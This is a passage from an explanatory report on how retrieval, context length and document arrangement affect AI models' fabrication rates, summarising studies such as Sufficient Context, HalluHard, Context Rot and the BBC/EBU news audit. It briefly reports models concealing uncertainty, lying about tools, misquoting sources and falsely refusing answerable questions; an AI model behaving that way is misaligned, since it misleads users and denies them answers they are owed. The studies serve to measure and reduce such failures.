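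The rate could be higher or lower for the excluded uses. A document gives the model the right answer to copy, which should reduce errors of memory. But it also allows errors that rarely arise in casual conversation, such as reporting last year's figure as this year's. Companies that use the API could measure the rate by replaying their own past conversations through a new model, as LinkedIn did, and checking the replies against the documents.

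### Simulations with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues took about 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models write the final reply. The rates estimated this way were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations from recent ChatGPT traffic.

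That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but errors were much larger for the categories related to hallucination. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identify six categories as the most closely connected with tools and long tasks, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. Average errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest, although a few extreme misses may account for much of that difference. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages.

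A second problem for outside researchers is that companies rarely show them a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the error in measuring concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The final reply may sound equally confident whether or not the model had doubts.

A public collection lets researchers compare models from different companies, which can't share private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned behaviour. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic test that uses artificial conversations. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, produced almost the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model. The ranking combines every kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show which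 company's models invent facts least often.

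## How much does retrieval reduce fabrication, and what does it leave?

Retrieval reduces errors most on short factual questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking got 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrong without browsing, but at most 5% with web search. Long answers improve less. When the models used web search to write cited answers to difficult questions, 31% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's still had a bad citation or lacked support in the cited source. Some errors remain because the model misreads a good source, or because the search finds text on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer and the model answers anyway.

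### Splitting the error rate in two

Retrieved text is sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. A model can misread sufficient text, and it can answer from insufficient text when it should abstain. The total error rate combines the two:

P(error) = P(sufficient) × P(error given sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(error given insufficient)

Suppose a support chatbot's search finds sufficient text for 85% of questions. The model answers wrongly 3% of the time when the text is sufficient and 40% of the time when it isn't. The overall error rate is 0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 8.55%, and 6 of those 8.55 points come from the 15% of questions with insufficient text. The company could improve the search or get the model to abstain more often when the text is insufficient.

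| | Questions with sufficient text | Errors on sufficient text | Errors on insufficient text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85% | 3% | 40% | 8.55% |
| Better search | 95% | 3% | 40% | 4.85% |
| Better abstention | 85% | 3% | 10% | 4.05% |
| Both | 95% | 3% | 10% | 3.35% |

Improving both search and abstention reduces errors little more than improving abstention alone, because the two changes remove many of the same errors. How much better search helps depends on the gap between the model's error rates with and without sufficient text. In the original chatbot this gap is 37 points, so each extra percentage point of successful searches removes 0.37 points of error. If a model is wrong equally often in both cases, better search lets it answer more questions but doesn't lower its error rate.

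Better search also can't find what a company never wrote down. If 10% of customers' questions are about things the company's documents don't cover, search can find sufficient text for at most 90% of questions.

### What models do with insufficient text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the two error rates separately. It counts text as sufficient if a reader could use it to give a definite, plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the same researchers, uses the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about what the error means and why it occurs is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name the laboratory. Text can be sufficient without being true, so an outdated help page can count.

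Human annotators labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts, and judged the text sufficient to answer the question in 63 of them (54.8%). Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of these labels without seeing the correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore used it to label three larger test sets. The text was insufficient for 22.6% of questions in the set where people had chosen the web pages by hand, and for about 55% in each of the other two.

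The table shows how five models did on the 115 human-labelled pairs. An answer is wrong if it doesn't match the reference answer. The last column applies the formula above.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: abstained | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 18% |
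| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 30% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each gave 21 wrong answers. Nineteen of Claude's came from insufficient text, so a better search would have prevented most of them. Flash's were split almost evenly between sufficient and insufficient text, and it would probably have been wrong about as often with a perfect search. The samples are small (Claude's 3.2% is two answers), and all five models date from 2024, so the method is now more useful than the rates.

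These rates also leave out some unfaithful answers. When the text was insufficient, GPT-4o still answered 23.1% of the questions correctly, by guessing or by using what it had learned in training. A faithfulness judge would count most of those answers as errors too, since the text didn't support them.

Adding retrieved text made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Fewer abstentions are an improvement if the new answers are correct, and many were. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, retrieval raised Mistral 7B's share of correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Its share of wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%, because most of the new correct answers replaced abstentions.

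Giving a model insufficient text can lead to more wrong answers than giving it none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient text, which may be harder, but that can't explain the whole difference. At least 22.6% of the questions in each test set had insufficient text, so even if all of Gemma's errors without text had fallen on those questions, it would have got at most 45% of them wrong.

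Blocking every answer when the text is insufficient would also block many correct answers, since the leading models got 35% to 62% of such questions right on the larger test sets. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The system withholds any answer that scores below a threshold the operator can set.

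This raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using the model's confidence alone. But Gemma gained nothing on the hardest test set, where it got only 18.4% of questions right to begin with.

Training a model to abstain was less successful. After training on examples that included "I don't know" as the answer when the text was insufficient, Mistral 7B abstained less often (2.2% of the time, down from 11.8%) and gave more wrong answers.

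### The same model with and without web search

In the SimpleQA result at the start of this section, the 40% comes from OpenAI's tests without browsing, and the other figure comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which cites 95.1% accuracy for gpt-5-thinking with web search. SimpleQA's creators estimate that about 3% of its reference answers are wrong, so there is little room for improvement. SimpleQA questions have one short answer, which often appears word for word on a web page.

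Fan and colleagues built a harder test from questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A typical medical question asks how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, according to authoritative guidelines. Another model then generates two follow-up questions, and every answer must cite its sources. For every subject except programming, a judge based on GPT-5-mini takes up to five claims from each answer, fetches the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks that each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds any.

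| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline rates, such as 30% for Opus 4.5 with search, average all four subjects, although three are measured by claim and one by answer. Across the three measured by claim, search cut the average rate from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

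Search didn't help in two cases, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming. Their fabrication rates rose slightly, but the increases are small enough to be chance. The legal result fits what happened with the commercial legal tools of 2024, which searched large databases and still gave many false or badly sourced answers. Most of the legal questions come from the study that tested those tools.

The rates without search are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the models had to cite sources from memory and a true claim with the wrong citation counted as a hallucination. A support chatbot without documents wouldn't normally have to do this. Part of the benefit of search in this test therefore comes from being able to look up citations.

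On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately.

| Research questions | Bad reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support in the cited source. A user who clicks on one of these citations finds a real paper on the right subject, and would have to read it to discover that it doesn't support the claim. One reason for the unsupported claims is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have described papers after seeing only an abstract. Claude also cited more encyclopedias and fewer research papers than GPT, which could explain part of the gap between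 them.

The judge's decisions about support matched those of two human annotators for 88% of about 120 claims, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. If the judge is equally accurate on the remaining claims, its errors could shift a rate by up to 12 points. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a shift of that size wouldn't erase the effect of search on the research questions.

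In a separate experiment with short questions, the models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about the obscure ones because traces of them appeared in the training data. If so, testing models with questions about people and contracts that don't exist may underestimate how often they invent details about real but little-known ones.

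### News questions put to search assistants

One of the largest human checks of deployed search assistants is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 real audience questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 responses.

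| Share of responses with a significant problem | All | Perplexity | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 30% | 36% | 37% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |

The widely quoted 45% includes responses that lacked context or confused opinion with fact, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The sourcing figure comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it covers claims that the cited source doesn't support, but it also counts responses that cite nothing. Without Gemini, the sourcing average falls from 31% to 18%. The accuracy figure is the best guide to how often users received something seriously wrong, and it was about one response in five for every assistant.

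Of the 1,053 responses that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant error in the quotation. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and they decided which errors were significant, so they had some incentive to be strict. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may also have caused sourcing errors that an ordinary question wouldn't. But many responses in the report are wrong by any standard. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, more than a month after his death.

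The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including extra ones chosen by individual broadcasters. The EBU and BBC cite a similar finding from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text.

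The BBC had run a smaller version of the audit six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of responses in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that difference could be due to chance, since there were only 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second. The comparison is also less exact because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round.

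Newer models have since replaced those in the audit, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The broadcasters hope to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. However, coverage of an EBU event in July 2026 still used the 2025 figures (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)).

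Two later tests suggest that chatbots handle deliberate misinformation fairly well. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the responses to 22 of those questions. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and none repeated the core misinformation about the sensitive civic topics. The recurring problems were more ordinary, such as old figures presented as current.

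### The errors that remain

A search can miss the right passage even when it exists. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of a project's server. The project's documents contain only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database under that ID. A single search for the project's name won't find them, so the model has to abstain or guess.

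A similar but wrong passage is more dangerous because it seems to answer the question. Full Fact found chatbots presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Pages about the Scottish and English rules can use almost the same words, so a search that compares meanings will give them similar scores. If only one reaches the model, nothing in the text shows that the user needed the other. A passage can also be wrong because of the kind of source it comes from. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as evidence.

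Outdated pages cause errors that a faithfulness check can't detect. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a 2006 BBC article, which supported the claim when the article was published. Detecting this error requires checking the article's date, which many document collections don't record reliably.

Retrieved passages sometimes disagree. For example, news reports of an earthquake give a higher death toll each day, and one search may return them all. Of the responses to a question about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Joren and colleagues classify contradictory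 text as insufficient unless something in it, such as a date, shows which version answers the question. A good response would give the latest figure with its date, or tell the user that the sources differ. Separately, the text can conflict with what a model learned in training.

Finally, a model can misread or misquote a correct passage, and better search would not prevent such errors. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity changed a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

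### Searching more than once

When the first results are incomplete, an agent can use them to write another query. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, explains that ordinary retrieval searches only once, before the model starts reasoning, so the model can't search for what is missing. In the server example, an agent would find the ID and then search for it.

Rashtchian and Juan describe a system that Google sells to businesses. It adds a step to this loop that checks whether the retrieved context is sufficient to answer the question. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions after surgery. The first search finds the medications and the diet. A checking agent compares the results and a draft answer with the question, finds that allergies are missing, and suggests a search for "rashes". The system writes the final answer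 only when the check passes.

Google tested its own retrieval system on 824 questions that require several facts, with 2,676 PDF documents to search. The system answered 90.1% correctly even when it also had to choose between the right collection and three unrelated ones. Google reports that it improves on ordinary retrieval by up to 34% on tests of factual accuracy. The test doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the system could have invented answers to anywhere from 0% to 9.9% of the questions.

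Repeated searching mainly increases the share of questions for which the system finds enough text to answer. It can't help if the hospital never recorded anything about allergies. Further searches may then return more related text, such as a general leaflet about rashes, and the system still has to recognise that the answer isn't there.

Mishra and colleagues warn that answering in several steps also gives errors more chances to spread. One of Google's test questions asks which of the two most watched television finales ran longer, and by how much. Answering it takes four steps: identifying the two programmes, finding the first running time, finding the second, and subtracting one from the other. If each step is right 97% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, the system will be wrong about 11% of the time. A second search can correct a mistake, but only if the system detects it.

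Letting a model decide when to search isn't enough by itself to reduce fabrication below the level of plain retrieval. In LinkedIn's replayed support conversations, the two basic agents that could make this decision hallucinated about as often as the plain retrieval system.

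## How do the amount and arrangement of text change the error rate?

An operator can give a model a few retrieved passages or whole documents. More text is more likely to contain the answer, but the model may use it less accurately. In Roig's tests, models fabricated more often with 200K tokens of documents than with 32K. However, comparisons like this change several things at once. If the refund chatbot receives all forty of a shop's help pages instead of one, the context is longer, the refund policy may be in the middle, other pages give different deadlines, and some answers require facts from two or three pages.

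Researchers have tested these causes separately, and some of them affect the best recent models much less than they affected older ones. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the right document was in the middle of the input. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by about 2 points with the document's position. There is less evidence that models have improved at handling passages that resemble the right one, and searches still often miss some of the facts when a question needs several.

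### The position of the right passage

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions from first to last. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or the end, and GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped most when the document was in the middle. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed some of the published data and found that accuracy barely changed between 10 and 30 documents when the right document always came first. Position therefore mattered more than the number of documents, at least up to 30.

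*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with newer models and 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
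| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did slightly better when the document came first or last. But each figure is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so chance alone would put it above zero. The models in the table answered without reasoning at length first. When two DeepSeek models did reason first, their accuracy was more even across positions. The test was fairly easy because the other 19 documents were random, so few would have resembled the right one.

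Some recent models still fail badly when their task is in the middle of a long context. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed each school maths problem in the middle of an 8K-token context. One Qwen model solved 4% of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi K2.5 40%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when the problem came last. The models had to work out which part of the text was their task, which is different from finding a fact. A support chatbot avoids this failure if its software puts the customer's question last.

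Models are not always least accurate in the middle of a text. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, accuracy was lowest there when models had to fill in a missing word or paragraph, but most models did best there when the missing piece was a sentence. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts reduced the weakness in the middle for one model. Cutting out the middle of a document is a poor solution for operators because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, text that is hard to use may still contain the answer.

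### Length by itself

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length by putting the evidence first, the question last and irrelevant text in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With about 30K tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24%.

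The irrelevant text might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced it with blank spaces. Then they blocked the model from using the filler, so it had the same text as in the short version, but spaced further apart. Accuracy still fell. With 30K tokens of blocked filler, Llama's accuracy dropped from 86% to 67% on maths problems and from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list. Moving the evidence next to the question, after the blank spaces, reduced the loss but did not remove it.

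The larger closed models of the time were less affected. With 30K blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and 1 on the multiple-choice ones. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths problems and lost 4 on the multiple-choice ones.

Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more fabrication, because errors can also be false refusals. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the model had to calculate x3 from the facts that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, it calculated that x2 was 100, but then responded that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

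Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by keeping a question and the sentence that answered it fixed while adding increasing amounts of other text. Performance fell as the text got longer, but placing the answer sentence in 11 different positions made no notable difference. Chroma works on retrieval software, so it benefits if long contexts look unreliable.

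In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations with a chat assistant. Each model received either the whole history, about 113K tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they abstained. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. This test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the full histories also contained misleading passages.

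Length alone seems to matter little for newer large models on easy questions. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid two related facts in a long list of unrelated ones. In one example, the first fact was that a company had launched a device called FitBand, and the second was that the company was based in Mumbai. Answering the question "Which smart wearable came from a company in Mumbai?" required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length from 10,000 to a million characters (roughly 2K to 200K tokens).

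### Questions worded differently from the answer

In many long-context tests, the question repeats words from the sentence that answers it, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *NOLIMA* (2025) removes most of this overlap. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the only relevant information in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32K tokens.

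Customers' questions often differ from company documents in the same way. A customer might ask, "Can you send this to Honolulu?" when the shop's policy is "We deliver only within the 48 contiguous states." The two sentences share almost no words, and the model needs to know that Honolulu is in Hawaii.

Small models are still poor at finding answers phrased in unfamiliar words. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the same test fell from 30.6% at 4K tokens to 4.0% at 32K. On a more conventional question-answering test, it fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. A small model chosen to save money could therefore do well on the conventional test and still miss such answers when used in a chatbot.

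### Several facts to combine

Banerjee and colleagues adapted *NOLIMA* so that each question needed two facts. To answer "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", a model had to combine a sentence mentioning that Stuart had been vegan for years with another mentioning that Brandade is made with salted cod. It also had to cite the lines it used. The table shows how often several models cited each fact in texts of up to a million characters.

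| Model | Cited the fact about the character | Cited the fact about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always found both facts, so the best models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025, did no better than GPT-4o on the first fact. The low rates for the second fact are harder to interpret, because a model that learned in training that Brandade contains fish can answer without the sentence that says so, and may not cite it.

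The researchers also tested false facts, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, so that models had to rely on the text instead of their own knowledge. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained highly accurate but cited the right lines less often. A company's rules can be just as unexpected. If a shop counts its return period from the order date, a model that assumes the usual delivery date will give customers the wrong deadline.

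### Similar but wrong passages

Adding passages normally also makes the context longer. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) kept the length almost constant and changed only how closely the wrong passages matched the question. Each context had 20 passages of about 50 words, and only one contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the wrong passages that a search engine ranked highest. The easier version replaced 15 of these with passages that the search engine ranked far lower.

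| Exact answers | Right passage alone | 19 similar passages | 4 similar, 15 dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Replacing similar passages recovered 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost. The easier version still contained four similar passages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining loss came from length. Qwen's gain of 4.5 points in exact answers could be chance, and it disappeared with passages of 80 words. A clearer effect is that Qwen included the right answer anywhere in its reply 9 points more often. Both models are tiny and date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment shows that similarity matters but not how much it matters for a current support chatbot.

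Chroma's 2025 test used much stronger models. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the correct answer was in a sentence that recommended writing every week. The researchers added sentences that almost answered the question, such as the best writing tip from a college professor or the worst writing advice from the same classmate. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to abstain when unsure. GPT models hallucinated most, often confidently giving the advice from one of the added sentences. A shop creates the same conditions for a model that answers from its help pages when those pages include last year's return policy, or separate rules for members and business customers.

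Reasoning before answering may help. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode on. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse when the text was divided among more documents, even though the total length and the position of the relevant information stayed the same.

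### Whole documents or retrieved passages

Retrieving passages instead of supplying whole documents can still give a model too much text. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found that with a good search engine, adding passages first raised accuracy and then lowered it, probably because the wrong passages that a good search engine returns closely resemble the right one.

A short list of passages often omits some of the facts needed to answer a question. Banerjee and colleagues used news questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. Across 2,255 questions, the ten highest-ranked passages contained at least one of the required facts 82% of the time and all of them only 19% of the time. The gap arises largely because the chances of finding each fact multiply. If a search finds each fact half the time, it will find both of two facts for about 25% of questions and all of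 four for about 6%.

They then had three models answer 50 of these questions with different amounts of text.

| | 4 passages | 10 passages | 50 passages | 200 passages | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with every fact supplied | 14% | 28% | 58% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5: correct | 58% | 60% | 72% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: correct | 38% | 44% | 58% | 70% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct | 24% | 36% | 56% | 68% | 68% |

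Accuracy kept rising up to 200 passages, or about 50K tokens, unlike in the 2024 study. Newer models probably handle irrelevant passages better, but extra text also helps more with these questions because each needs several facts.

The last column isn't a fair comparison with the others. When using whole articles, the researchers supplied every article the question needed, plus 20 others, while the search had to find the facts among 609 articles. The difference therefore measures how much an imperfect search worsens the results.

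GPT-5 got 58% of questions right with four passages, although only 14% of questions had all their facts in those passages. Most of its correct answers must have relied on partial evidence, outside knowledge, luck or another passage with the same information. Many would fail a faithfulness check. When the models also had to cite their evidence, they did worse with more text. GPT-5 answered correctly and cited every required line for 34% of questions with four passages, but for only 22% with 200.

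A second test by Banerjee and colleagues is fairer because both methods used the same 11 research papers. The questions identified a paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. On the 38 questions that the papers could answer, all five models scored higher with the whole papers than with the three best passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 with the papers and 0.57 with the passages, and GPT-5 scored 0.61 and 0.55. A passage from the middle of a paper often doesn't include the author or title, so a model can't tell whether it comes from the right paper.

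With retrieved passages, the models falsely refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with whole papers. Refusing was correct for the 12 unanswerable questions, and when these were included, the two methods scored about the same. The better method therefore depends partly on how many of the users' questions the documents can't answer. The sample is small, but three open models showed the same advantage for whole papers on a larger set of 200 questions.

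*When Context Overwhelms* (April 2026) directly measured hallucination in one reasoning model, K2-Think-v2, given between 5 and 100 documents. On questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, the hallucination rate was 10.3% with retrieval and 12.3% with the full text. That difference could easily be chance if the study's roughly 7,160 answers were spread evenly over its three methods and three test sets. In conversations based on several documents, rates ranged from about 20% to 33% across retrieval, full text and a hybrid of the two, and did not rise steadily as irrelevant documents were added.

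On questions about whole stories, the hybrid and the full text scored higher than retrieval on overlap with the reference answers. But all three scores were 0.05 or lower out of 1, and none of the model's answers in the whole study matched a reference exactly. The model wrote long answers and the references were short, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the answers were right.

Whole documents seem better when answering a question requires several facts or depends on which document a statement comes from, as long as the system can identify which documents to supply and they fit in the context. The 609 news articles came to 1.2 million tokens, more than many models can accept.

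### Where errors fall in a long answer

The length of the answer also affects the error rate. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had models summarise documents of 1K to 8K tokens in up to 30% of the original length. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used a classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how well the document supported the claims in each part. The table shows their results for Wikipedia articles, averaged over the eight document lengths.

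| Part of the summary | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also generally did worst near the end of their summaries. Mistral was the exception among the four models. Summaries of 100 to 200 words showed a similar but smaller decline. The last part of Llama's summaries also scored lowest for scientific papers, medical papers and government reports.

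Summaries might naturally end with minor details that are harder to verify. To test this, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while the scores for Llama's summaries kept falling. The researchers suggest that as a summary grows, the model relies more on what it has already written and less on the document. Llama's attention weights, which indicate how much it uses each earlier piece of text, shifted in this way, and Mistral's did not. That fits the explanation, but two models are too few to establish it.

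When the software instead summarised a 7K-token document in sections and then merged the results, the score for the last part rose from 0.64 to 0.75. With 2024 models like these, a person who checks only the opening paragraphs of a long summary may therefore miss errors later on. Chroma found a related weakness in 2025 models when it asked them to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. Accuracy fell as the sequence grew, and the models placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the beginning.

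## How do the question, the instructions and the conversation change the error rate?

A chatbot can answer two customers differently from the same help page if one asks a complete, neutral question and the other insists on a discount that doesn't exist or gives the important details one message at a time. In 2025 tests, telling models to be brief made some of them up to 20% worse at resisting false information. In a 2026 test, spreading a question over several messages lowered retrieval systems' scores by about 12% on average.

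Most of these experiments measure accuracy or test general knowledge, and few count fabrications about a supplied document, so they are better evidence of which conditions cause errors than of how many errors a support chatbot will make.

### When the document contradicts what the model learned

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed facts in documents and recorded whether models followed the text or their memory. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They first asked each question without the passage to get the model's answer from memory. Then they altered the answer in the passage, for example by multiplying a number by 0.1 to 10, and asked again with the passage included.

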